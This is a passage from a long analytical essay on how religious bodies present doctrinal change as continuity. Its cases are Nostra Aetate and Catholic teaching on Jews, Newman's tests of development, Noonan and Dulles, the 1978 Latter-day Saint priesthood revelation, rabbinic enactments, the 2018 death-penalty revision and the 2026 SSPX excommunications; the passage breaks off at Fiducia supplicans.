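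Nostra Aetate weakened replacement theology but did not end it. The same sentence describes the church as "the new people of God". This raises the question of what became of the old people, and the bishops offered only Paul's answer that God has not taken back his gifts. They did not state that God's covenant with the Jews is still in force, though later popes and Vatican documents did.

### A return or a reversal?

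In the section on the Jews, the bishops cited no Church Father, pope or earlier council. They relied on the Bible and on a constitution that the same council had approved the year before. This was unusual, since most of the council's documents are full of references to earlier teaching. In the section on Muslims, the bishops cited an eleventh-century letter from Pope Gregory VII to a North African ruler. Friendly precedents for the section on the Jews existed, such as the medieval bans on forced baptism and the catechism of 1566. But anyone who cited Innocent III as a protector of Jews would also have had to deal with his statements about their perpetual servitude.

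Nostra Aetate appeals to unbroken teaching only once, on a different point, where the bishops wrote that the church "has always held and still holds" that Jesus died freely because of the sins of all people. The church has always taught this, and the teaching undercuts the deicide charge, because if everyone's sins caused his death, no single people can be blamed for it. But for most of the church's history, Christians believed the deicide charge as well.

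The bishops gave different reasons for acting when they did. Bea told them in 1963 that the Nazi crimes made the statement necessary, because Nazi propaganda might still be influencing Catholics. Cardinal Giacomo Lercaro of Bologna denied that the war had caused the change. He attributed it to the church's deeper understanding of its own nature and worship, including how much of the Mass came from Israel. But Catholics had read Romans and the Passover story for nineteen centuries, and Lercaro's account does not explain why they came to read them differently within twenty years of the Holocaust.

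The evidence supports reading Nostra Aetate as both a return to Paul and a reversal of later teaching. Romans is older than any of the Church Fathers' writings against the Jews, and Liénart argued from texts that every bishop accepted as God's word. But the New Testament also contains the verses the Fathers had relied on, so going back to scripture could not settle the matter alone. The bishops had to decide which passages should govern the others, and they rejected the choice most Catholic preachers had made.

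The council reversed some teachings more fully than others. On collective guilt, it contradicted what Catholics had commonly heard from the pulpit, but nothing an earlier council had defined. On punishment, it removed Innocent III's reason for keeping Jews in servitude, without mentioning him or the laws that followed. It never repudiated the Council of Florence's decree on the Jewish law. Melloni calls the change a paradigm shift, which is fair when the declaration is compared, as he does, with how Rome taught about Jews and treated them only a century earlier. The conservatives who asked for proof from tradition also had a point, because the council could cite Paul but no earlier council or pope who had drawn the same conclusions from him.

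## How traditions explain a change as continuity

The conservatives who asked the Second Vatican Council for proof from tradition had identified a problem for any religious body that claims divine guidance. If its leaders admit that an old teaching was wrong, believers may wonder why God allowed the mistake and whether the new teaching is also wrong. On the Vatican's news site, Andrea Tornielli calls Nostra Aetate an "irreversible turning point", but earlier Catholics presumably thought their teaching about Jews was irreversible too.

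Noonan writes that a change in moral teaching leads people to ask how someone could have gone to hell yesterday for an act that is virtuous today, and what else might change. He thinks these worries justify a presumption in favor of existing rules, and he guesses that most proposed changes would do harm. But he thinks a church can survive admitting its errors. According to Swaner's review of his later book, Noonan compares such a church to parents who admit mistakes in raising their children and to court systems that allow appeals. The comparison is limited because neither parents nor courts claim that God protects them from error. The Catholic Church claims this protection only for teachings that meet certain conditions, so admitting an error damages it most when the old teaching seemed to meet them.

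Catholic leaders also can't announce that God has told them something new. *Dei Verbum* (1965), the Second Vatican Council's constitution on revelation, states that Christians await "no further new public revelation" before Christ returns, and that the church's teaching office may teach only what it has received. A pope who changes a teaching must therefore show that the new version was in some sense already part of what the church received.

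### From no change to growing insight

The simplest account is that nothing has changed. Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet, a seventeenth-century French bishop, held that the church had only found better words for what it had always taught. He cited this constancy as evidence that Catholicism was true, in contrast to the shifting beliefs of Protestants. The account removes the problem of trust completely, but a single clear change is enough to refute it. Noonan finds it unbelievable when applied to morals.

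Spanish theologians of the same century accepted that teaching advances and explained each advance as a logical deduction from earlier teaching. If Jesus was fully human, and every human being has a will, then Jesus had a human will, even if no verse mentions one. A conclusion reached this way is as certain as its premises. But deduction can't explain a reversal, because nobody can deduce that slavery is wrong from the premise that it is acceptable. Noonan allows that a theologian might start from a more basic premise, such as "love your neighbor", but he doubts that logic alone would be enough.

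John Henry Newman, whose theory became the most influential, compared doctrine to things that grow. A child's beliefs mature, a poem can mean more than the poet consciously intended, and a society discovers what an idea means by living with it. He thought communities develop an idea by arguing about it and discard earlier views that turn out not to fit. Around 1900, a group of Catholic thinkers called the Modernists went further and treated doctrine as an expression of changing human needs. Pope Pius X condemned them in 1907 because their account left nothing fixed for a doctrine to be faithful to.

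In *Dei Verbum*, the bishops of 1965 adopted the idea of growth without the Modernists' conclusion. They taught that the church's understanding of what the apostles handed down grows through believers' study and contemplation, their spiritual experience, and the preaching of bishops. Noonan finds this attractive but warns that people who think they are seeing more deeply into Christ may be seeing only their own feelings. His answer, that the church must judge which it is, offers limited reassurance because people need a theory of development only when the church's earlier judgment is in doubt.

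*A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* challenges the assumption that growth always means improvement. Early Christians condemned the persecution of heretics, but their medieval successors ran the Inquisition. The paper suggests that the church as a whole advances while particular teachings may get worse for a time, much as a young teenager can behave worse than an obedient eight-year-old and still be growing up. This view makes it easier to admit past errors, but the paper accepts that nobody can know in advance which teachings will turn out to be wrong.

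### Newman's seven tests and Nostra Aetate

Newman knew that people could defend almost any corruption as growth, so he proposed seven "notes", or tests, for telling growth from corruption. Newman Reader reproduces the chapter that sets them out, *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*. He thought some tests were stronger than others, and he mainly had in mind beliefs about God, the church and the saints. Nostra Aetate is a hard case for these tests because it broke with centuries of preaching.

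Newman looked first for preservation of type, the way young birds grow into birds and not fishes. The declaration passes this test because the bishops kept the church's basic picture of itself and of Christ, who died for everyone's sins. But the test is easy to pass, since Newman allowed that a butterfly develops from a grub even though it looks nothing like one.

Continuity of principles is harder to judge. For Newman, principles are the general and permanent commitments that govern how doctrines grow. The council relied on the principle that God keeps his promises, which Paul had applied to Israel. Christians who taught that the Jews were under a curse relied on the principle that God punishes a people who reject him, and they could cite scripture too. Whether the council's teaching counts as continuous depends on which principle one takes as basic. Newman illustrated this test by writing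 that Judaism "was rejected when it rejected the Messiah", which is awkward for anyone who uses him to defend the council. He was writing about a religion that he thought had lost its guiding principle, not about every Jew, but in 1965 the bishops told Catholics not to present the Jews as rejected by God.

The declaration does well on Newman's test of power of assimilation. Newman believed that a living idea absorbs material from outside and makes it its own. Bea's staff drew on Jules Isaac's work and on advice from Jewish organizations, and the council turned what it accepted into an argument from Paul. A hostile critic would say that modern opinion had absorbed the church instead. Answering that objection requires showing that the original idea survived, which Newman's other tests are meant to establish.

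Newman's test of logical sequence requires only that a result look, in hindsight, like the natural outcome of the original teaching, even if no one reasoned toward it step by step. The council's case looks natural to someone who starts from Paul, but starting from John Chrysostom's sermons against the Jews would lead to a very different conclusion. The declaration therefore passes only if the sequence begins with the New Testament and skips much of what came next.

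Newman's fifth test is anticipation, or early hints of the later teaching, which may be "vague and isolated". Public Discourse (2025) cites the catechism of 1566, Augustine's belief that God still had a purpose for the Jews, and a bull that Calixtus II issued in 1120 to protect them. These meet Newman's standard, and Romans is a stronger example. But Cunningham writes in *Themes in Post-Nostra Aetate Catholic Ecclesial Documents* that Christians had not seriously tried to affirm Judaism's value for the church since New Testament times.

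Most of the difficulty comes from the sixth test, conservative action upon the past. A true development, Newman wrote, "corroborates, not corrects" the thought it comes from, and one that merely contradicts and reverses earlier doctrine is "certainly corrupt". Public Discourse replies that there was no reversal, because no pope or council had ever taught a doctrine about the Jews that specifically contradicted Vatican II. This defense is strong on the deicide charge but weaker on the idea that God had punished the Jews, since Innocent III's letter about their perpetual servitude was part of church law. A defender can answer that the letter was law and not doctrine, but that distinction would have done little to protect a medieval bishop who preached the opposite.

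Newman's account of conversion offers one other possible defense of the declaration. He thought that a convert to the true religion drops his false beliefs indirectly, by accepting the truths opposed to them. The council did something similar when it affirmed God's love for the Jews without mentioning the popes who had written of their guilt. But Newman was describing someone who leaves a false religion for a true one, and Catholics do not think of their own church's history that way. So the declaration passes Newman's test only if the past means formal definitions and excludes sermons and church law.

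Newman's last test is chronic vigor. He expected corruptions to die out, so a teaching that lasts is probably sound. Nostra Aetate has lasted sixty years, and Catholics have built on it. In 1980 John Paul II called present-day Jews the people of God's covenant with Moses. In 2015 a Vatican commission wrote that Jews undoubtedly share in God's salvation, but it also insisted that Christ is the only savior and called it a mystery how both could be true. The commission did not present its text as binding doctrine.

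Sixty years is short by the church's standards, though, and the older teaching about Jews lasted many times longer. If duration were the only test, contempt for Judaism would be the sounder development. Newman might have classed that contempt as decay, his term for a lifeless custom that lingers and then suddenly collapses. It did collapse quickly, but it is hard to call it lifeless when it had shaped laws, sermons and violence across Europe.

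Catholic leaders have since described reform in terms easier to meet than Newman's sixth test. O'Collins (2012) recounts that Pope Benedict XVI contrasted two readings of the council, one as "discontinuity and rupture" and the other as reform. Benedict added that true reform combines continuity and discontinuity at different levels. By that standard, the bishops could correct what Catholics had taught about Jews as long as they kept something deeper unchanged.

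### Noonan's displaced principles

Noonan tries to explain how a deeper teaching overturns a more specific one. In each of the four changes he examines, a principle that was already part of Christian teaching replaced the one the church had treated as decisive.

| | Principle given up | Principle that replaced it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usury** | A loan gives no right to profit | Judge the lender's situation, not the loan | Forbidden became lawful |
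| **Marriage** | No marriage can be dissolved | Keeping the faith matters more than keeping a human relationship | Forbidden became lawful |
| **Slavery** | War gives a right to enslave, and a slave's children belong to the owner | In Christ there is "neither free nor slave" | Permitted became unlawful |
| **Religious freedom** | Error has no rights, and force may keep people faithful | Faith must be free | Required became forbidden |

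The marriage case shows how this works over a long period. Jesus forbade divorce, but Paul wrote that a convert whose unbelieving spouse leaves is no longer bound. In 1585 Pope Gregory XIII extended this exception to enslaved Africans in South America. They had no way to find out whether a husband or wife left behind in Africa would stay with them, and the pope feared that they would abandon Christianity if they could not remarry, so he dissolved their earlier marriages. By 1924, when Pius XI dissolved the marriage of two non-Catholics, the exception had grown far beyond Paul's words, but popes could justify each extension by the same concern for faith.

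Noonan thinks new principles win acceptance through experience as well as argument. People had to live with a practice and then judge that experience in the light of the gospel. Over centuries, they saw what slavery and religious persecution did to everyone involved. Social conditions also mattered, since people who had never known a society without slaves could hardly picture one. Noonan concludes that the church should aim for consistency with Christ, not with every past rule.

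Noonan's theory also fits Nostra Aetate, which is not one of his four cases. Catholics had explained the Jews' position by the principle that God punishes unbelief, and the council replaced it with the principle that God is faithful to his promises. Both were already in the Bible. But the theory can't show that the council chose correctly, because a tradition as old and varied as Catholicism contains principles that would support many different changes, including bad ones. Noonan accepts that no rule can predict which changes will come, and the limits he sets (love of God and neighbor, justice and charity) are broad.

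### Dulles's objection

In his review in First Things, Avery Dulles argues that Noonan overlooks a difference between two kinds of teaching. When the church defines a revealed truth, such as a belief about Christ, it draws out something implicit in the original faith, and the result is permanent. Social teaching applies fixed principles to changing societies, so the specific rules may change while the principles stay the same.

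One view is that the church adapted its rules on lending to a new economy. On religious freedom, Dulles argues that nineteenth-century popes were condemning governments that seized church schools and suppressed religious orders. He also argues that Vatican II claimed only a right not to be coerced in religion, not a right to be wrong about it.

Some of Dulles's corrections damage Noonan's argument. As evidence that John Paul II had changed the church's teaching on slavery, Noonan quoted him confessing a "sin of man against man" at a former slave depot in Senegal. Dulles found that the pope was talking about the slave trade, which earlier popes had repeatedly condemned. Noonan also relied on a 1993 encyclical in which John Paul II listed slavery among acts that are "intrinsically evil", meaning wrong in every circumstance. The same list includes deportation and degrading working conditions.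 Dulles points out that governments routinely deport individuals, and that after a disaster nobody may be able to provide decent working conditions. If the pope did not mean the label strictly in those cases, its use for slavery is weak evidence that he meant it strictly there.

Still, the doctor's case works only if the patient's condition explains the whole change. It explains much of the change on usury but much less of the change on executing heretics, which Dulles's review never directly discusses. He writes that people once regarded an attack on the established religion as a civil offense, and that the principle of not coercing consciences "remains constant". But church courts judged heretics and handed them to rulers for burning, and theologians defended the practice for centuries, so even if the principle was constant, it did not protect those people.

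Much of the dispute depends on how generally one states a principle. Through every change, Catholic teaching on lending has kept the principle that borrowers must be treated justly, but it has kept little of the principle that a loan gives no right to profit. Someone who looks for continuity can nearly always find it by stating the principle more generally, and Dulles never explains what evidence would persuade him that a reversal had occurred. Noonan therefore has the better account of what changed for ordinary believers and why. Dulles does make it harder to claim that the church has formally contradicted itself, which may matter more to a Catholic who worries about the church's authority.

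### New revelation and rabbinic enactment

Latter-day Saints believe in continuing revelation, so they do not have to show that a new teaching was already contained in an old one. In 1978 their leaders could end the racial bar on the priesthood without arguing that scripture had always required them to. That August the apostle Bruce R. McConkie told church teachers to forget whatever he and earlier leaders had said that contradicted the new revelation, because they had spoken with limited understanding.

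Continuing revelation makes change easier to announce but does not remove the problem of trust. In 1949 the First Presidency described the bar as a direct commandment from God, so believers must explain either why God commanded it or how prophets came to say so falsely. Outsiders can check the council's use of Romans by reading the text, but they cannot check a revelation that way. Even so, the 1978 letter presents the change as continuous with earlier teaching. Its phrase "long-promised day" recalls earlier presidents' statements that the bar would end.

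Rabbis can also issue a *takkanah*, or enactment, which changes what people must do without claiming that the underlying law was wrong. Deuteronomy cancels debts every seventh year, and lenders became reluctant to help the poor as that year approached. According to the Mishnah, the earliest major collection of rabbinic law, Hillel responded about two thousand years ago by creating a document that transferred a lender's claims to a court, which could still collect them. The biblical rule stayed in force, but it no longer cancelled those debts.

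The ban on polygamy attributed to Rabbi Gershom of Mainz (often called Rabbenu Gershom) forbade Jews in the communities that accepted it to take a second wife, on pain of excommunication. The Bible lets a man have more than one wife, and Deuteronomy regulates how his sons by two wives inherit. The ban withdrew that permission without declaring polygamy immoral or accusing Abraham and Jacob of sin.

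Rabbis could make exceptions to the ban on polygamy because it had not abolished the older permission. Under a later procedure, a hundred rabbis from three regions may release a man from the ban, for instance when mental illness leaves his wife unable to accept a divorce. Some authorities thought the ban had expired in 1240, at the end of the fifth millennium in the Jewish calendar, but Ashkenazi Jews, whose traditions come from northern Europe, still treated it as binding. In 1950 Israel's Chief Rabbinate extended the rule to Jews whose communities had never adopted it.

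An enactment lets religious authorities change a practice without calling their ancestors wrong, but it also keeps them from saying so when it is true. Rabbis who ban polygamy by enactment, for example, don't acknowledge that a man who took a second wife in the year 900 wronged his first. Enactments also work only for conduct. Rabbis can forbid a marriage by decree, but no bishop could have ended the charge that Jews were guilty of deicide that way, because the charge was a claim about guilt and was either true or false.

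### The death penalty in 2018

For most of its history the Catholic Church taught that a state may execute people for grave crimes. Catholics who still defend this teaching cite Paul's statement in Romans 13 that a ruler "does not bear the sword in vain", a profession of faith that Innocent III required of former heretics, the catechism of 1566 and a 1954 speech by Pius XII. Feser (2019) reproduces a list of such texts compiled by a group of prelates.

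John Paul II narrowed the church's teaching on the death penalty. According to The New York Review of Books (2024), his 1995 encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* described growing opposition to executions as a sign of moral progress, and the 1997 catechism called cases that would justify one "very rare, if not practically non-existent". He still allowed execution if a society had no other way to protect people. *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr*, written two years later, argued that the change was larger than it looked. The practical change, from permitting executions to discouraging them, was small. But the church had once taught that executing the guilty was good in itself, because it restored justice and treated criminals as responsible for their acts. Now the pope presented it as harmful to respect for life, and tolerable only as a last resort.

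Pope Francis went further on May 11, 2018, when he approved a new paragraph for the catechism, which the Vatican published on August 2. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *New revision of number 2267 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church* (2018) first acknowledges that execution was "long considered" an appropriate response to some crimes. It then gives three reasons for the change: a growing awareness that people keep their dignity even after serious crimes, a new understanding of punishment, and more effective prisons. The paragraph concludes that executions are "inadmissible" because they violate a person's dignity, which nobody may attack, as printed in The Irish Times' *Catholic Church rules out capital punishment in all circumstances*.

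Cardinal Luis Ladaria, who headed the congregation, wrote to the bishops that this was an "authentic development of doctrine" and did not contradict earlier teaching. According to Aleteia (2018), he explained that earlier authorities had understood punishment differently and had found it harder to stop criminals from reoffending. Francis had argued, in a remark quoted by Catholic World Report, that there was no contradiction because the church had always defended the dignity of human life. This is Dulles's kind of argument, in which a constant principle is applied to a new situation.

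The American philosopher Edward Feser, one of the revision's most persistent critics, argues in *Pope Francis and capital punishment* (2018) that the legitimacy of execution, at least in principle, is an infallible teaching that no pope can change. Forty-five Catholic academics and clergy asked the cardinals to urge Francis to reaffirm that teaching. Some of them opposed the death penalty in practice, or could have done so consistently, because they objected to the reason given for the revision. Feser (2023) notes that even some Catholic supporters of abolition thought the revised paragraph was badly worded.

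Defenders of the revision have tried to read it in a way that avoids a contradiction. The theologian Barrett Turner, whose analysis Feser (2023) discusses, rejects the reading that execution is wrong by nature, because that would be an outright reversal, which Ladaria had denied. An essay in Commonweal points out that the paragraph avoids the term "intrinsic evil", and compares the new rule to a total ban on using nuclear weapons. The theologian Robert Fastiggi calls the revision a deepening of John Paul II's principles, and accuses Feser of posing a false choice between a change of doctrine and a mere judgment about present conditions.

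Ladaria's explanation covers only part of the older teaching. Better prisons can explain why society no longer needs executions for protection, but not why execution attacks a person's dignity, since a prisoner in 1300 had as much dignity as one today. Better prisons also don't affect the older argument that some criminals deserve to die, which never depended on the quality of prisons. The explanation therefore depends mostly on the "new understanding" of punishment, and a new understanding that rejects the old one is hard to distinguish from a correction.

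Feser relies on the long agreement of popes and theologians, but the ban on usury had at least as much support. Anyone who accepts that the church could narrow that ban needs a further reason why the death penalty is different. Feser's objection to the wording is stronger, and *Dignitas Infinita* (2024) has made the contradiction harder to avoid. In it, the Vatican's doctrine office stated that the death penalty violates human dignity "regardless of the circumstances", which leaves little room to argue that it was acceptable in past circumstances.

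## How believers received the changes

Cardinal Ladaria told the bishops that the new paragraph on the death penalty did not contradict earlier teaching, but he could not make Catholics agree. Theologians use the word "reception" for how members respond to an official teaching, whether they accept, ignore or reject it. Conduct and belief do not always change together. Latter-day Saints began ordaining Black men within days of the 1978 announcement, but many members still repeated the old reasons for the bar thirty years later.

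### The summer of 1978

On June 9, so many people in heavily Latter-day Saint towns were making phone calls that it was hard to get through. Kimball describes drivers honking in the street and staff weeping at headquarters. Monroe Fleming, a Black member, said it was "like not feeling you're a guest in your father's house anymore".

Local leaders applied the new rule at once. A Manhattan lawyer recalled that leaders there ordained the church's Black men and boys the following Sunday. Marcus Martins, whose mother had sold her jewelry to help pay for the São Paulo temple, put off his wedding after the invitations had gone out because he could now serve a mission. Ruffin Bridgeforth, the president of the Genesis Group, became a high priest and gave his wife, who used a wheelchair, a blessing that he could not have given her before the change.

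Camilla Kimball, the president's wife, had feared that the change would split the church. The only organized protest that historians have found was a full-page advertisement in the *Salt Lake Tribune* on July 23. Its sponsors, who called themselves Concerned Latter-day Saints, argued that ordaining Black men meant repudiating the Book of Abraham, and asked whether members would "remain true to their former revelations". *Repudiating the Pearl of Great Price* (2014), a post on the history blog Juvenile Instructor, traced the advertisement to the Apostolic United Brethren, a polygamous group outside the church. The sponsors' chairman, Joseph Jensen, claimed more than 2,000 supporters and said that the church had already excommunicated many of them. Even if all of them had still been members, they would have been about one in 2,000 of the church's four million members.

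According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Right after the Mormon church gave blacks the priesthood* (2018), researchers and people who belonged to the polygamist group at the time say its membership jumped as Latter-day Saint families who opposed the change joined. Within a few years the group had its own temple, and it has never ordained Black men.

Nobody counted the members who disagreed and kept quiet, or who stopped attending. A news report reproduced by Mormonr quotes a church spokesman, Jerry Cahill, who found "grateful acceptance" even in an all-white congregation in South Africa, but people seldom complain about a revelation to a visitor from headquarters. The evidence supports only the claim that very few members left in an organized way and that local leaders did not refuse to carry out the change.

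### The explanations that outlived the bar

Members wrote to Bruce R. McConkie asking how to reconcile the revelation with what he had taught. He replied in an August talk, *All Are Alike unto God* (McConkie, 1978), that it was time "disbelieving people repented and got in line". In the same talk, he asked church teachers to forget earlier statements that contradicted the revelation.

McConkie's request covered less than it seemed to. The prediction that Black men would never receive the priesthood in this life contradicted the revelation, so members had to give it up. A theory about why God had withheld the priesthood did not, because the First Presidency's letter gave no reasons. McConkie kept a version of the theory. Earlier in the same talk, he said that God offers the gospel to different peoples in a set order, and that leaders could "only suppose and reason" that the order depended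 on "our premortal devotion and faith".

The church sent other mixed signals. The issue of the *Church News* that carried the announcement also ran an article discouraging interracial marriage, reportedly because the apostle Mark E. Petersen wanted it. Lester Bush was the historian who had traced the bar to Brigham Young, and in 1983 Petersen asked Bush's local leader to call him in.

McConkie's reference book *Mormon Doctrine*, which taught the premortal explanation, stayed in print with the church's publisher until 2010, according to Religion News Service's *Forty years on, most US Mormons still believe the racist priesthood/temple ban*. In 2012 a Brigham Young University professor told the *Washington Post* that the bar had helped Black people because they had not been ready for the priesthood, and compared them to a child who asks for the car keys too young. The church rejected his reasoning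 that month but maintained that nobody knew "precisely why, how or when" the bar began, although historians had been publishing the documents for almost forty years. The quoted words still appear in a newsroom statement by The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

The church finally disowned the explanations in December 2013, in an online essay called "Race and the Priesthood". In the central passage, quoted in MPR News' *Mormon church explains past ban on black priests* (2013), the church disavows the theories that black skin is a sign of a curse or reflects "actions in a premortal life", that mixed-race marriages are a sin, and that any race is inferior to another. The essay was part of a series on disputed questions, and church officials declined to comment.

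The essay left open whether God had wanted the bar. A web page by The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025) goes further. It attributes Young's reasons to ideas common at the time and acknowledges that there is "no documented revelation" behind the bar's origin. It also advises members not to speculate about that origin. A reader could fairly conclude that Young made a mistake, but the church does not draw that conclusion.

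Members have reached different conclusions. In 2016 the writer Jana Riess and the political scientist Benjamin Knoll surveyed 1,156 people who identified as Mormon and 540 who once had, according to the BH Roberts Foundation's *2023 CFLDS Methodology*. They asked whether the bar was "inspired of God" and his will for the church until 1978. Of the current members, 37 percent said they knew it was, 25.5 percent said they believed it was, and 22 percent said they knew or believed it was not.

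Members of color were more likely than white members to call the bar God's will (70 percent against 61), and also more likely to be troubled by it. Among African Americans, 67 percent called it God's will, but the sample included only 50 of them. Among former members, 83 percent did not think the bar was God's will. The bar may have driven people out, or people who leave a church may stop believing that God guided its past leaders.

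A later survey seems to show a more divided church. The BH Roberts Foundation questioned 2,625 current members in 2023, and Cranney and Coates (2024), in *How Do Members Explain the Priesthood and Temple Ban?*, report that about a third agreed that the bar "was uninspired and was implemented and maintained primarily by racism", about a third disagreed, and the rest took no side. This does not show that opinion has shifted since 2016, because the statement joins two claims, and a member who thinks that Young erred but that his successors kept the bar out of loyalty has no good answer to give. In both surveys, a large share of members, four decades on, had accepted the change without concluding that the old rule was wrong.

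### Teaching Catholics about Jews after 1965

Nostra Aetate changed what Catholics were to believe and teach about other people. A parish could not comply through a single act, such as an ordination, so the Vatican had to keep explaining the declaration.

In 1974 Paul VI set up a Commission for Religious Relations with the Jews. In guidelines issued that December, the commission asked Catholics to learn how Jews understand themselves, and told preachers to take care with readings that seem to show the Jewish people in a bad light. It also condemned antisemitism, although Cardinal Bea had told the bishops in 1965 that the church reserved the verb "condemn" for heresy.

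A second text, issued in 1985, addressed the hostile verses in the Gospels, which the council had avoided. The commission suggested that some of them reflect quarrels between the early church and the synagogue, long after Jesus's time. Teachers could now explain such a verse without repeating the accusation or denying that the Bible contains it. Jewish organizations welcomed parts of the text but thought it treated the Holocaust too briefly.

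The commission's 2015 document addressed conversion, which the council had left to God's timing. It stated that the Catholic Church neither conducts nor supports any institutional mission directed at Jews, but that individual Catholics should still bear humble witness to their faith in Jesus. Together, the three texts went well beyond the council's 17 sentences of 1965, though they had less authority.

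Schoolbooks changed early, at least in the United States. Around 1960, Rose Thering, a Dominican sister, found many passages in Catholic textbooks that blamed Jews for the crucifixion. Studies by Eugene Fisher in the 1970s and Cunningham in the 1990s found that the cruder accusations had largely disappeared. Lessons about the Pharisees and the trial of Jesus improved more slowly, probably because they retold Gospel stories in which Jewish opponents are the villains.

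The Good Friday prayer for the Jews shows that a settled change can be partly reversed. The 1970 missal replaced the old prayer for their conversion with one asking that they grow in love of God's name and in faithfulness to his covenant. In 2007 Benedict XVI gave priests wide freedom to use the earlier missal, which still contained a prayer for conversion. After Jewish protests he rewrote it in 2008, but the new version asks God to enlighten Jews' hearts so that they recognize Jesus as the savior of all. Italy's rabbis withdrew from the next joint Day of Judaism. The Church now has two official prayers that ask for different things for the Jews, though most Catholics never hear the 2008 prayer because their parishes use the newer missal.

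Little survey evidence exists on whether Catholics stopped believing that Jews were guilty of Jesus's death. In 2004, after the release of Mel Gibson's film *The Passion of the Christ*, the Pew Research Center found that 26 percent of Americans held Jews responsible, up from 19 percent in a 1997 poll. Those figures cover people of every religion. In Anti-Defamation League surveys from around 2010, nearly half of respondents in Poland, an overwhelmingly Catholic country, agreed that Jews were responsible.

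Someone who answers yes may mean every Jew or only the authorities who, in the council's words, pressed for the execution. Still, the Polish figure suggests that two generations of corrected teaching had not reached or persuaded everyone.

### The Society of Saint Pius X

The council's most determined opponents gathered around Marcel Lefebvre, the archbishop who had fought the text on religious freedom. In 1970 he founded the Society of Saint Pius X, whose priests celebrate the older Latin Mass. He objected above all to religious liberty and to the council's friendliness toward other churches and religions, so Nostra Aetate was only part of his complaint. In 1988 he consecrated four bishops without the pope's permission, and John Paul II declared that all five men had excommunicated themselves.

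Benedict XVI lifted the four bishops' excommunications in January 2009, hoping to end the split. That week Swedish television broadcast an interview in which one of the bishops, Richard Williamson, denied that the Nazis had killed Jews in gas chambers. Jewish leaders and many Catholics were appalled, and the Vatican announced that the Society would have no recognized place in the church until it accepted the council. The Society eventually expelled Williamson. But in 2012 another of the four, Bernard Fellay, listed Jews with Freemasons and modernists among the "enemies of the Church" who had opposed the Society's recognition. The Society replied that he had used "enemies" as a religious term and meant no hostility to Jews as people.

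Pope Francis was more accommodating than his critics expected. He allowed the Society's priests to hear confessions validly, and later let bishops authorize them to witness marriages. By 2026, though, only two of the four bishops consecrated in 1988 were still alive, and the Society decided to consecrate more.

On May 13 Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, head of the Vatican's doctrine office, warned that the plan was "a schismatic act" that would bring excommunication (*Statement of His Eminence Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández*, 2026). The Society went ahead on July 1 at its seminary in Ecône, Switzerland, citing a "state of necessity". An estimated 15,500 people attended the five-hour Mass, according to PBS News' *Vatican excommunicates schismatic bishops and priests and warns their followers*.

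The next day, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Decree* (2026) declared that the four new bishops and the two who consecrated them, Fellay and Alfonso de Galarreta, had incurred automatic excommunication. It warned priests and lay Catholics that joining the schism would bring the same penalty. The Dicastery also declared the Society's clergy schismatics, according to Catholic News Service's *Why the SSPX dispute was never really about the Latin Mass*.

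The Society is small but growing. WHYY's *Vatican declares Society of St. Pius X in schism, excommunicates bishops* (2026) reports the Society's own count of 751 priests and 264 seminarians. The Catholic Church has about 400,000 priests, or roughly 500 for every one in the Society. The Society has lasted more than half a century, long enough to recruit men born well after the council they reject.

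The doctrine office mentions neither Jews nor the council in its decree. The Society had rejected parts of the council's teaching, including its approach to Judaism, since 1970, and Rome negotiated with it for much of that time. Rome imposed its heaviest penalties in 1988 and 2026, when the Society created bishops. Catholic authorities evidently tolerate members who reject a revised teaching more readily than members who set up their own hierarchy.

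### Catholics and Jews after sixty years

Relations between Catholics and Jews are far better than in 1965 but more strained than they were ten years ago. In 2017 Orthodox rabbis from Israel, Europe and the United States issued a joint statement welcoming the change in Catholic teaching, which was remarkable given how firmly Joseph Soloveitchik had opposed theological dialogue. The strain followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the war in Gaza.

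Several hundred rabbis and scholars wrote to Pope Francis that autumn asking for solidarity. He replied that antisemitism is a sin against God. But many Jews felt that he treated the attack and Israel's response as equivalent, and they objected again in November 2024, when he suggested that experts should investigate whether the war met the definition of genocide. A month earlier, in a letter to Catholics in the Middle East about the evil behind war, he had cited John 8:44, where Jesus tells Jewish opponents that their father is the devil. Christians had used the verse against Jews for centuries. Francis was not writing about Jews, but Catholic specialists in interfaith dialogue were dismayed that nobody at the Vatican had caught the reference.

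Marking the declaration's sixtieth anniversary in October 2025, Leo XIV told a general audience that the church does not tolerate antisemitism, and he admitted to misunderstandings and conflicts that political circumstances had made worse. These recent quarrels are mostly about Israel's conduct and the pope's words on it, which Nostra Aetate does not address. Jewish critics could appeal to the declaration against a pope's careless citation, which suggests that both sides now treat it as settled.

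### Humanae vitae: a refusal that most lay Catholics ignored

Many Catholic couples expected the church to relax its ban on contraception after newspapers published a report from a papal commission in 1967. Most of the commission's members had concluded the year before that the church should do so. But in July 1968 Paul VI issued the encyclical *Humanae vitae*, which kept the ban on every method except timing intercourse to the woman's infertile days. He explained that the commission had not been unanimous, and that its majority had used criteria at odds with what the church had constantly taught.

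Many Catholics had already stopped obeying the ban on contraception when Pope Paul VI reaffirmed it in the 1968 encyclical Humanae Vitae. The demographers Charles Westoff and Larry Bumpass found that about 30 percent of married Catholic women in the United States used a forbidden method in 1955, about half in 1965 and about two-thirds in 1970. The encyclical did not visibly slow the trend. More than 600 American theologians and other scholars eventually signed a statement of dissent. Canada's bishops wrote that Catholics who had sincerely tried and failed to accept the teaching could follow their conscience.

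The gap between Catholic teaching and lay opinion on contraception has since widened. In 2016 only 8 percent of American Catholics told Pew that contraception was morally wrong. In a 2014 poll of Catholics in twelve countries for the broadcaster Univision, 78 percent supported contraception, though support was much weaker in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Critics argue that when faithful people weigh a teaching over decades and decline to live by it, their judgment is evidence that it is mistaken. They can point to usury, where theologians learned from the experience of decent bankers. John Paul II replied in 1981 that the church's sense of the faith "does not consist solely or necessarily in the consensus of the faithful". Otherwise a majority could vote away any demanding rule. He is right that a consensus can be wrong, since most Catholics once accepted slavery. But his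 reply gives the church no clear way to tell whether believers reject a teaching because they lack the courage to follow it or because they have noticed a mistake.

### Fiducia supplicans: bishops who would not apply a permission

On December 18, 2023, the Vatican's doctrine office, under Fernández, issued *Fiducia supplicans* with the pope's approval. It allowed priests to give short, spontaneous blessings to same-sex couples and to others in unions the church does not recognize. Priests could not use a fixed ritual or do anything that resembled a wedding. Fernández insisted that the teaching on marriage was unchanged and that priests were blessing the people, not the union.

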